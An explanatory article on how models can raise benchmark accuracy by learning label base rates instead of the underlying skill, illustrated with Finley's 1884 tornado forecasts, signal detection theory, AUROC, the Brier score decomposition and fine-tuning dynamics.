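# Models learning benchmark base rates instead of the underlying skill

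## What does it mean for a model to match a benchmark's base rate?

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score an AI model. On many benchmarks, some answers are correct more often than others, and a model can learn those frequencies in training. Its score may then rise even though it is no better at judging individual questions. Anyone who evaluates a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, has to distinguish this effect from real improvement. American scientists argued about the same problem in 1884, over tornado forecasts.

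### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of eighteen districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. He published his results that July. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pools them into one table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
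|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured his success by accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were correct. His accuracy was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster could do better "without any study of the meteorological record" (transcribed in Halbert, 2021, *Finley's Tornado Predictions*). The forecaster only has to predict "no tornado" every time, which is correct for 2,752 of the 2,803 forecasts in the pooled table, or 98.2%. Gilbert said that Finley's work showed progress, but he objected to counting the forecast of a rare event and the forecast of its absence as though the two were equally hard. The constant forecast has higher accuracy than Finley's even though it misses all 51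 tornadoes, while Finley caught 28 of them with 72 false alarms.

In this table, each case is one district in one forecast period, and its label is whether a tornado occurred there. The base rate of a label is the share of cases that carry it, which for tornadoes is 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%. A table that counts every combination of forecast and label is called a confusion matrix. Per-class recall is the share of cases in a class that the forecaster got right. Finley's recall was 54.9% for tornadoes (28 of 51) and 97.4% for their absence (2,680 of 2,752). With two classes, these figures are also called the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

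Balanced accuracy is the mean of the per-class recalls. Always answering "no tornado" gives recalls of 0% and 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, as it is for any constant answer to a two-class task. Finley's balanced accuracy is much higher, at 76.1%.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce reached an equivalent result in November 1884 by a different argument. He supposed that an infallible forecaster made some fraction of the forecasts and a random one made the rest, and calculated what fraction would produce Finley's table. It equals the recall for tornadoes minus the share of tornado-free cases that had a false alarm, or 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. The constant forecast scores zero on this index. Adding one to the index and halving the result gives balanced accuracy.

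Finley published only yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose he had also given each district and period a score, with higher numbers where a tornado seemed more likely. The score above which he issues a warning is his decision threshold (the "criterion" in signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies such judgements). If he raises the threshold, he gives fewer false alarms and misses more tornadoes, but his ranking of the cases by danger doesn't change.

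Discrimination is how well that ordering separates cases of one class from cases of the other. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, one with a tornado) scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold doesn't change it.

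The same holds for more elaborate adjustments. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a framework for judging classifiers' probabilities, observes that rescaling scores without changing their order cannot add discrimination. Such rescaling can improve calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If Finley were calibrated, tornadoes would occur in about one in ten of the cases to which he gave a 10% chance, but he could still be poor at distinguishing cases with tornadoes from cases without them.

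CAWCR's teaching page on forecast verification, *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, points out that Finley also warned too often, forecasting roughly twice as many tornadoes as occurred. Suppose he had withdrawn half of his 100 warnings at random. On average, he would have kept 14 hits and 36 false alarms, with 37 misses and 2,716 correct forecasts of no tornado. He would have warned 50 times for 51 tornadoes, and his accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%. But he would have known nothing more about the weather and correctly forecast half as many tornadoes, and his balanced accuracy would have fallen from 76.1% to about 63%.

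Base-rate matching is a change in how often a forecaster or model gives each answer that brings its answers closer to the test's label balance without improving its ability to tell cases apart. The coin toss is a crude form that makes the forecasts worse, because it discards good warnings as readily as bad ones. A higher threshold would discard the weakest warnings and leave the ordering intact, and this gentler form is the concern with language models.

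### From tornadoes to language models

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to answer grade-school word problems, and its metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching at least in part. The share of exact matches is the same kind of accuracy as Finley's.

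Matching base rates helps a model more when it picks from a short list of answers, as with yes/no questions, sentiment labels or multiple choice, a format that 40% of the reviewed benchmarks used at least partly. It helps little on word problems, where the solution can be almost any number.

Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Finley's score of 96.6% had little construct validity as a measure of skill at forecasting tornadoes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) remarks that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities.

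A language model has scores too, although users rarely see them. The model works on text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The exponential of a token's logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, is the probability that the model assigns to that token as the next one. For a yes/no question only two logits matter much, and the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" can serve as the score. If the model always gives the likelier of the two words, its decision threshold on this score is zero. (A model that reasons at length before it answers has no single pair of logits that settles the matter. Researchers can instead ask it the same question many times and take the share of runs that end in "yes".)

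Suppose training adds the same amount to the logit of "yes" on every input. Every score rises by that amount, so more cases end up above zero and the model answers "yes" more often. The order of the cases stays the same, so the AUROC does too. If the model used to answer "yes" too rarely for the benchmark, its accuracy will usually go up, by an amount that depends on the base rate.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, usually on a narrower set of data, can cause such a shift. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are questions with the desired answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader or a program rewards some of them, and the algorithm makes the rewarded kind more probable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation)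 reduces the computing resources needed for either method by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. In all of these methods, a correct answer counts the same whether the model reached it by examining the case or by leaning towards the more common label.

The claim is that fine-tuning can raise a model's benchmark score by changing how often it gives each answer, without changing how it ranks the cases. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, puts this strongly, saying that fine-tuning "shifts the output threshold without changing the decision policy".

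In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models that accept images whether a photograph of a retina showed signs of disease. They measured both AUROC, computed from the probability of an affirmative first token, and accuracy, computed from the model's answer. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on two Brazilian datasets. On held-out photographs from those datasets, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. The AUROC rose by 0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On other datasets, accuracy rose by 1.2 points and the AUROC by 0.002. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changed how the models turn the signal they already had into answers and confidence.

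Base-rate matching would raise accuracy and leave AUROC flat, but that pattern does not prove that base-rate matching took place. To show that, one also has to count the model's answers before and after training and check whether their proportions moved towards the label balance. Accuracy can rise for other reasons. One of the models that Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned gained accuracy largely because it had been abstaining on most cases and gave verdicts after fine-tuning.

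### Memorised answers and cues in the input

When a model's score looks inflated, people usually suspect that it has seen the test rather than that it has matched the base rate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a case where a model had seen the test. In a music-harmony task, a hidden test checks four vocal ranges that the task instructions never mention. When prompted to list its instructions, the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated all four ranges.

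This sort of knowledge is about a particular item, whereas a model that has learned only the base rate, such as that 70% of the labels are "neutral", cannot identify which items have that label.

Some researchers nevertheless classify both as contamination, the exposure of a model to benchmark data during training. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by Xu, Guan, Greene and Kechadi, sorts contamination into four levels. The most severe is exposure to the test questions with their answers. Label distributions belong to a milder "information level", along with metadata and outside reviews of the benchmark. *DCR* (2025), which builds a measure of contamination risk on these levels, uses as an example ArSen, an Arabic sentiment dataset whose sentences are 70% neutral, 15% positive and 15% negative. A model might read about the 70% figure, later recognise the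 dataset, and lean towards "neutral" without ever having seen a test sentence. Always answering "neutral" would score 70%, against 33% for random guessing among the three labels.

Standard checks for memorisation can miss base-rate matching. One check compares a model's score on the original items with its score on paraphrases of them. As *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) explains, a model that memorised the published items does better on the originals, while a model that has the skill does equally well on both. But a paraphrased item keeps the same label, so a model that favours the more common answer will favour it in both versions and look like a model with the skill.

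As another check, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) trained a model on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on the originals of both halves. A gain on only the half it had seen suggests memorisation. But if both halves have the same label balance, learning to match the base rate raises the score on both, and the gain on unseen items can be mistaken for a transferable skill.

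A private test set does not rule out base-rate matching either. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by the remedy each one defeats, and argues that holding a test set out prevents only the direct leak of its items. A model can still use what it has learned about the population the items come from. The paper's concern is familiar templates, such as word problems that a model solves until someone changes the names and numbers. Label balance seems to belong in the same category, since it is also a property of the population. A secret test set drawn from the same source as the training data will have nearly the same balance, so matching the base rate will raise a model's score there too. It stops helping under label shift, when the base rate differs between two datasets but the cases within each class stay alike.

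Familiarity with a task includes knowing its label balance, along with things like the expected answer format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one model may outscore another only because it has had more exposure to the test task. The paper studies a remedy called train-before-test, in which researchers train every model on the task before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether the models learned to judge the cases or to guess the labels in the right proportions.

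Base-rate matching also differs from reliance on cues, which are input features that happen to correlate with the label on one benchmark. Relying on cues can raise the AUROC, while leaning towards the more common answer on every input leaves it unchanged. Finley, for example, complained that his more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory. A forecaster who noticed that districts with more observers send in more tornado reports could use that pattern to rank the cases in Finley's records better than chance while knowing nothing about storms.

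## How can accuracy rise when the model tells the classes apart no better?

Accuracy is a weighted average of the two per-class recalls, and the weights are the shares of the two classes on the test. With π as the base rate of positives:

accuracy = π · TPR + (1 − π) · TNR

Finley's π was 0.018, so his accuracy was 0.018 × 0.549 + 0.982 × 0.974 = 0.966. An extra percentage point of recall on tornado-free cases would have raised his accuracy 54 times as much as an extra point on tornadoes. On a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the two recalls count equally, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

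Lowering the threshold raises TPR and reduces TNR, and raising it does the reverse. Accuracy rises when the gain in recall for one class exceeds the loss for the other, with each weighted by its class's share of the cases. This can happen without any change in how the model ranks the cases. How much accuracy can rise depends on how the scores are distributed, for which signal detection theory has a standard model.

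### The equal-variance model

Signal detection theory helped explain why radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, a problem that L. H. Garland reported to the Radiological Society of North America in 1949 (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). They disagreed partly because some needed less evidence than others to report disease. Two radiologists who differ in this way can differ in accuracy even if they are equally good at telling X-rays that show disease from those that don't.

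In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of positive cases follow a normal distribution, and so do the scores of negative cases. The two distributions have the same standard deviation, but the positives have the higher mean. The sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If scores are measured from the midpoint between the means, positives average d'/2 and negatives −d'/2. A threshold c then gives:

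TPR = Φ(d'/2 − c)

TNR = Φ(d'/2 + c)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A positive c means the model is biased toward answering "no". For a language model, the score is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, divided by the standard deviation of that difference within a class. Adding a positive constant to every "yes" logit therefore lowers c without changing d'.

Sensitivity fixes the AUROC. The score of a random positive minus the score of a random negative has mean d' and standard deviation √2, so the chance that it exceeds zero is:

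AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

With d' = 1, the AUROC is 0.76. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy sketches a proof that the AUROC equals an observer's accuracy on a different task, picking the positive from a pair that contains one positive and one negative.

The table shows one such model as its threshold changes twice. The model has a d' of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76 in every row except the last, which shows a constant answer for comparison.

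| Positives on the test | Threshold | TPR | TNR | Share of "yes" answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 9.1% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 20% | 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 38.5% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 18.8% | 97.0% | 6.1% | 81.4% | 57.9% |
| 20% | always "no" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

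### Repairing a threshold

On the balanced test, the model's threshold starts 1.5 standard deviations above the midpoint. The model labels only 9% of the cases positive and misses five positives out of six. Moving the threshold to the midpoint raises accuracy by 12.3 points, because the true positive rate rises by 53 points while the true negative rate falls by 29.

The model's scores already contained the information that separates the classes before training, so a user with access to them could have had the same gain by choosing a new cut-off. Someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude that training had taught the model something about the task. The gain is still useful to anyone who relies on the yes/no answers, since the model now finds most of the positives. On a balanced test, a cut-off at the midpoint gives this model its highest possible accuracy, 69.1%, and it would need a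 higher d' to exceed that.

### Exploiting an imbalance

On the test with 20% positives the midpoint is no longer the best place. Suppose the threshold rises slightly from some score x. A few hits become misses, in proportion to π times the density of positives at x. A few false alarms become correct "no" answers, in proportion to (1 − π) times the density of negatives there. Accuracy peaks where the loss and the gain are equal. In the equal-variance model the density of positives at x, divided by the density of negatives, is exp(d'x), so the peak is at:

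c = ln((1 − π)/π) / d'

Locke and Robinson (2021) give the formula in this form in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*. Landy measures the threshold from the mean of the negatives instead of from the midpoint, which adds d'/2. At π = 0.5, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is the midpoint. At π = 0.2, the logarithm is ln 4, so the best threshold for a model with d' = 1 is 1.39 above the midpoint.

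Moving the threshold from the midpoint to 1.39 raises accuracy by 12.3 points, the same gain the repair produced on the balanced test. Out of 1,000 cases, 200 of them positive, the model now finds 38 positives, down from 138, but it labels 776 of the 800 negatives correctly, up from 553. Balanced accuracy falls by 11 points.

A model that always answered "no" would score 80% on this test. The model with its threshold at the midpoint scores lower, although it has real information about the cases. At the best threshold, it beats the constant answer by only 1.4 points. On the balanced test, the midpoint threshold beat any constant answer by 19.1 points.

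Both changes move the threshold towards the most accurate place for the test being used, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. On the balanced test, the model was doing poorly on one class, and the change corrected this. On the unbalanced test, it did equally well on both classes before the change, then got most of the rarer class wrong, which raised accuracy because that class counted for only a fifth of the score. Whether a threshold is badly placed therefore depends on the test. A threshold of 1.5 lowered accuracy by 12 points on the balanced test but would score 81.4% on the unbalanced one.

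At the most accurate threshold, the model answers "yes" in 6% of cases, although 20% are positive. A threshold of about 0.60 would make the two shares equal, but accuracy would then be 78.4%, below the 80% from always answering "no". As positives become rarer, the most accurate threshold rises and the share of "yes" answers approaches zero. When 5% of cases are positive, that threshold is 2.94. The model then identifies fewer than 1% of the positives, and its accuracy is about 0.01 percentage points higher than that of always answering "no".

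Weaker models gain more accuracy from the imbalance. With 20% positives, a model with d' = 2 would go from 84.1% at the midpoint to 88.8% at its best threshold. A model with d' = 0 can only guess, and would go from 50% to 80% by always answering "no" instead of tossing a coin. Locke and Robinson's analysis of a listening experiment shows the same dependence on sensitivity. Participants told high tones from low ones, and a correct "high" earned four times the reward of a correct "low". A fourfold reward shifts the best threshold by ln 4 / d', the same distance as a 20% base rate does. But the participants could hear the difference well, with a d' of about 3.5, so the best threshold was only 0.40 from the midpoint.

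In this model, Finley's recalls correspond to a d' of 2.06 and a threshold 0.91 above the midpoint. The most accurate threshold at a 1.8% base rate would have been 1.93 above it. If the equal-variance assumption held for his judgements, he could have reached 98.4% accuracy with that threshold, beating the 98.2% of Gilbert's constant "no tornado" forecast. He would have issued about 14 warnings instead of 100 and caught 9 tornadoes instead of 28.

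### Threshold shifts in language models

Two language models can get about the same score while making opposite errors. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared models on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, rarely called the tool even when it should have. Phi-3.5-mini, with 0.64, called it on most examples. The two models were about equally good at separating examples that needed the tool from those that didn't, so on this benchmark Gemma needed a lower threshold for calling it and Phi needed a higher one.

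Dong and colleagues then moved the threshold deliberately. They wrote questions about physical situations, such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and found that most models answered "yes" too rarely. In four of those models, they found a direction in the internal activations that separated the model's "yes" answers from its "no" answers. Adding this direction while the model ran made "yes" more likely. They then trained an unmodified copy of each model to reproduce the altered model's output probabilities, whether or not the altered model's answers were right.

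On new questions of the same kind, accuracy rose by one to five points. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four, although for two of them the measurements were too imprecise to rule out a modest change. The threshold shift carried over to six other benchmarks, and AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its old value on the five where Dong and colleagues could compute it. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to say "yes". Where a model had already been saying "yes" too readily, balanced accuracy mostly fell or stayed about the same, with a worst drop of about ten points.

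On the yes/no questions, much of the shift was a bias toward the word "yes". When Dong and colleagues reversed the wording, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the shift changed sign, as it would if a constant had been added to the "yes" logit. They also trained the same four models on correct labels, and accuracy on new questions of this kind rose by 17 to 24 points. Sensitivity increased, and the threshold moved close to its proper place. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels can therefore change sensitivity and the threshold at once, so a rise in accuracy has to be divided between them.

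A sentence in the prompt can move the threshold without any training. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. By the formula above, the best threshold for d' = 1 falls from 1.39 at 20% to −1.39 at 80%, a distance of ln 16, or 2.77. Equivalently, when the stated base rate changes from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer should add 2.77 to the log-odds of "AI" for every text.

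Six models that had only been pretrained, meaning initially trained on large amounts of text, shifted by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. After post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Part of this difference arises because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general. Landy reports that people usually move their threshold in the right direction, but not as far as they should in theory.

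The base rate stated in the prompt moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the right direction. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the prompt said. Sensitivity (d') changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so the separation between threshold and sensitivity was good but imperfect. Post-training, by contrast, lowered d' by 0.34 on average across the six model families, which moving the threshold could not do.

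### Probabilities instead of yes and no

A model that states probabilities has no threshold to move, but it can gain from the base rate in the same way. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of a positive and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, split the score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

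Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, one groups the cases by the forecaster's probability. Reliability is the squared gap between each group's forecast and its share of positives, averaged over all cases, so zero is best despite the name. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of positives and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. It is high when the share of positives differs widely between groups. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which depends only on the test.

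The next table gives the parts for four forecasters at a 20% base rate. The first two give every case the same probability. The other two convert the d' = 1 model's scores into probabilities, one assuming that half of the cases are positive and the other using the correct figure of 20%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
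| Always 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| d' = 1, assumes 50% positives | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.199 |
| d' = 1, assumes 20% positives | 0 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.135 |

A forecaster who switches from a constant 0.5 to a constant 0.2 cuts the Brier score by more than a third but still cannot tell one case from another. The constant 0.2 also scores better than the third forecaster, who has real information about the cases but misjudges how common positives are. If the third forecaster learns the base rate, the score improves by 0.064. All of that improvement comes from the reliability term of the Brier score, and the AUROC stays at 0.76.

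A forecaster that always predicts 0.5 can reduce its loss by 0.090 just by learning the test's base rate, which is a single number. Learning to rank cases with an AUROC of 0.76 then reduces the loss by another 0.025.

Adjusting a model's forecasts doesn't change their resolution as long as forecasts that were different stay different, so resolution can show whether a Brier score improved because the model got better at telling the classes apart. But it can't replace d' or AUROC when two tests have different base rates. A model with d' = 1 has a resolution of 0.025 when 20% of cases are positive and 0.051 when 50% are, because there is more uncertainty to remove when the classes are balanced.

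*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split from squared error to all proper scores, which are those where forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper.

### Where the model breaks down

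The formulas for d' and the best threshold assume that positive and negative scores are equally spread out. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption "particularly suspect", and warn that without it d' varies with the threshold. Suppose negative scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while positive scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Calculating d' in the usual way, from the recalls at a single threshold, gives 0.5 with the threshold at 0, 1.0 with the threshold at 1, and 1.5 with the threshold at 2. Sensitivity seems to triple, though the scores haven't changed and the AUROC is 0.67 throughout.

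When the two classes' scores have unequal spreads, the best rule uses two thresholds. Landy points out that the two curves cross twice, so both very low and very high scores are more likely to come from the more variable class. In the example above, the most accurate rule on a balanced test is to say "yes" above 1.18 or below −1.85. A model that learned to treat its lowest scores as positive would raise its AUROC, because that changes the order of the cases.

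Language models do show unequal spreads, at least in their confidence. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three models answer factual questions and scored each answer by the average log-probability of its words. The standard deviation for wrong answers (the negatives), estimated from the shape of the ROC curve, was 0.52 to 0.84 times that for correct answers (the positives). Cacioli's scores measure a model's confidence in its own answers, and scores on a yes/no benchmark may be spread differently, but the result makes it risky to assume equal variances without checking.

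Cacioli also compared the base version of Llama-3-8B with the version tuned to follow instructions. The tuned model discriminated less well by AUROC, scoring 0.773 against the base model's 0.836. A form of d' that allows for unequal variances was almost the same for the two, at 1.39 and 1.45, while their thresholds differed by 0.48. Cacioli reads this as a sign that instruction tuning mainly changed the threshold. The AUROC is the safer guide here because, unlike d', it does not assume normally distributed scores, and the tuned models' scores departed from a normal distribution.

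AUROC values are comparable only if the cases and their labels stay fixed. In Cacioli's experiment they changed with the model's answers, because a case was positive only if the model had answered it correctly. Cacioli raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0.1 to 2.0. The base Llama model's AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The AUROC rose because the model produced different answers and the wrong ones were easier to recognise by their low probability, not because the model had gained any knowledge.

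With more than two classes, accuracy is still the sum of each class's base rate times its recall, but the model no longer has a single threshold. Each answer has its own logit, so with three labels a model can shift two of the logits independently relative to the third.

AUROC offers less protection when there are three labels, because a preference for one label can change the AUROC of another. Suppose the labels are neutral, positive and negative, and sentences are ranked by their probability of "neutral". One sentence has logits of 0, 1 and 0 for the three labels, and another has 0, 0 and 1.5. The first ranks higher, with a probability of 0.21 against 0.15. Adding 1 to the logit of "positive" on every input changes the probabilities to 0.11 and 0.12, which reverses the order. Comparing the labels two at a time avoids the problem, because a constant added to one logit shifts the difference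 between any two logits by the same amount on every input, so the ranking stays the same.

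## Why does training pick up the label balance so easily?

A model can learn a benchmark's label balance from the labels alone. Every training example is evidence of the balance, and 500 examples are enough to estimate a 20% base rate with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Learning to judge individual questions is harder, because the model has to find features of the input that predict the label. The usual training objective rewards both, but the model tends to learn the label balance first.

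### Prediction minus label

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic score under another name. If z_k is the logit of answer k, p_k is its probability, and y is the correct answer, the loss is:

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is p_k. The term −z_y contributes −1 for the correct answer and nothing for the others. So the gradient is the prediction minus the label:

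∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1 for the correct answer, and p_k for any other

For a yes/no question with a single score, the gradient with respect to that score is p − y, where p is the probability of "yes" and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50% on every case, but only 20% of cases are positive. Out of 100 cases, 20 push the score up by 0.5 each and 80 push it down by 0.5 each, so the average push is 0.3 downwards.

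Some models have an output bias, a trainable number b that they add to the score on every input. All of these pushes act on it, so its average gradient is:

∂L/∂b = average prediction − π

A free bias therefore stops changing only when the average prediction equals the base rate in the training data. The proportions of final answers can still differ from the label balance, as they did for the d' = 1 model at its most accurate threshold.

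The weight on an input feature x has the average gradient of (p − y)x. Early in training, when the model gives nearly the same p to every case, this splits into two parts:

average of (p − y)x = (p − π) · (average of x) − covariance of x and y

Only the covariance helps the model tell the cases apart. The other part pushes the prediction towards the base rate through every feature whose average isn't zero. On a hard task, where no single feature is strongly related to the label, the covariances are small and this push can dominate.

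### The optimal constant solution

A model that ignores its input does best by predicting the label frequencies every time. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) find that several kinds of learner approach this optimal constant solution before they learn the task itself.

Their theory covers linear networks, which only multiply the input by matrices of weights and add biases. Such a network learns the relation between inputs and outputs as a sum of separate patterns, the singular modes of the input–output correlation matrix. In a two-layer network that starts from small weights, each pattern grows along an S-shaped curve. Solving their equation for the halfway point gives:

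t = (τ / 2s) · ln(s / (d · a₀) − 1)

Here s is the strength of the pattern (its singular value), a₀ is its starting size, d measures how much the inputs vary along it, and τ is a constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. A pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn.

A bias is equivalent to an extra input that equals 1 on every example. Because all examples share this input, it strengthens the pattern that links the average input to the average output. This pattern produces the optimal constant solution. Rubruck and colleagues prove that it is the strongest pattern, and that the network therefore learns it first, if all examples resemble one another to some degree and each has the same total similarity to the dataset, in both inputs and labels. Their main task meets these conditions exactly, and ordinary image datasets nearly meet them for inputs.

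That task had eight items with three correct labels each. The labels formed a hierarchy, and more items shared the labels at the top than those at the bottom. Rubruck and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, on a version with handwritten digits as the items. Early in training, the networks' outputs changed but hardly differed between digits. The average output approached the label frequencies, then moved away as the networks learned to tell the digits apart.

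The same happened with small photographs and with celebrity faces, which were labeled with 40 attributes, some much more common than others. Most of these runs used squared error as the loss, but networks trained with cross-entropy also approached the constant solution on the faces and on a task with two digits, one twice as common as the other.

Ten people then learned the hierarchical task over three days. On each trial they saw one of eight planets, chose the three plants that belonged to it, and received full feedback. Early on, they became worse at rejecting plants from the top of the hierarchy when those plants were wrong. These were the plants that were correct most often. A second group of 46 people showed the same pattern, though they learned more slowly. The comparison with networks is only qualitative. Still, linear networks without biases learned the task without this dip in performance,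 so learning the task doesn't require it.

In the linear theory, the phase lasts until the next-strongest pattern catches up, so it is short when some feature predicts the label well and long when all the features are weak. Shallow networks left the phase sooner than deep ones.

### Language models without an output bias

Many language models have no output bias. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) write the logits of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models as Wy, with no bias term, where y is the vector that the model's layers produce for the next token and W is a matrix with one row per token. Even when a model has an output bias, training may not use it. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) trained translation models with an output bias. The models learned to output the overall token frequencies within a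 few hundred updates, yet the bias hardly moved from its starting value.

The shift must then come through other weights. If training adds the same vector c to y on every input, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" changes by (W_yes − W_no) · c. This change is the same for every input, so it acts like a bias.

Rubruck and colleagues confirmed that a network can reach the constant solution this way. Convolutional networks without bias terms still approached it on ordinary digit images, which have much in common. When the researchers placed each digit class in its own region of a larger image, so that different classes shared no pixels, the networks no longer went through this early phase. Prompts from a single benchmark usually share instructions and format, and probably resemble one another at least as much as the digits do.

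Pretraining produces something similar for the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues found that, in each model family they tested, a single direction in the space of y encodes how often each token occurs in a large body of text. The size of y along this direction, λ, measures how heavily a prediction relies on those frequencies. In the Llama models they tracked, λ was high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and fell as the text went on. It stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, which made the passage much less informative without changing its length. The models thus use token frequencies mainly when the context provides little other information. However, these are frequencies in general text, and fine-tuning on an unbalanced benchmark may encode the label balance in other directions.

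Language models go through an early phase like that of the image networks. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that the predictions of four models first approached the plain token frequencies and later diverged from them. In the Pythia models, the direction that Liu and colleagues describe formed within the first few thousand training steps.

Even when a model already knows a great deal, fine-tuning changes its broad tendencies faster than its knowledge. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) trained three models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. To separate topic, style and facts, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 of the abstracts, changing one of the three at a time, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each version.

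In Zhang and Wu's experiments, the models' preference for biomedical topics and academic style grew quickly, and at the start of a document, 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts were enough to produce most of the change. Their preference for true statements over altered ones grew slowly. Training well under 0.1% of the parameters with LoRA shifted the topic and style preferences about as much as training all of them, but it hindered the models in learning facts. A higher learning rate strengthened the topic and style preferences without helping the models learn facts. Zhang and Wu did not study benchmark labels, but a preference for one answer is even simpler to learn than a preference for a topic, so a small LoRA adapter should have ample capacity for it.

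### Cross-entropy and accuracy reward

Suppose 80% of the correct answers are "yes" and a model cannot tell the cases apart, so it gives "yes" the same probability q on every input. Its cross-entropy is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8. If the evaluator samples the model's answers, the model answers "yes" 80% of the time and scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the evaluator takes the most likely answer, the model always answers "yes" and scores 80%.

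Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one maximises the accuracy of the sampled answers. If one label is correct 80% of the time and the model gives that label with probability q regardless of the question, its expected accuracy is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. This rises until q reaches 1, where the model always gives the more common label.

| Probability of "yes" | Cross-entropy | Accuracy of sampled answers |
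|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 56.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 68.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 77.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 79.4% |

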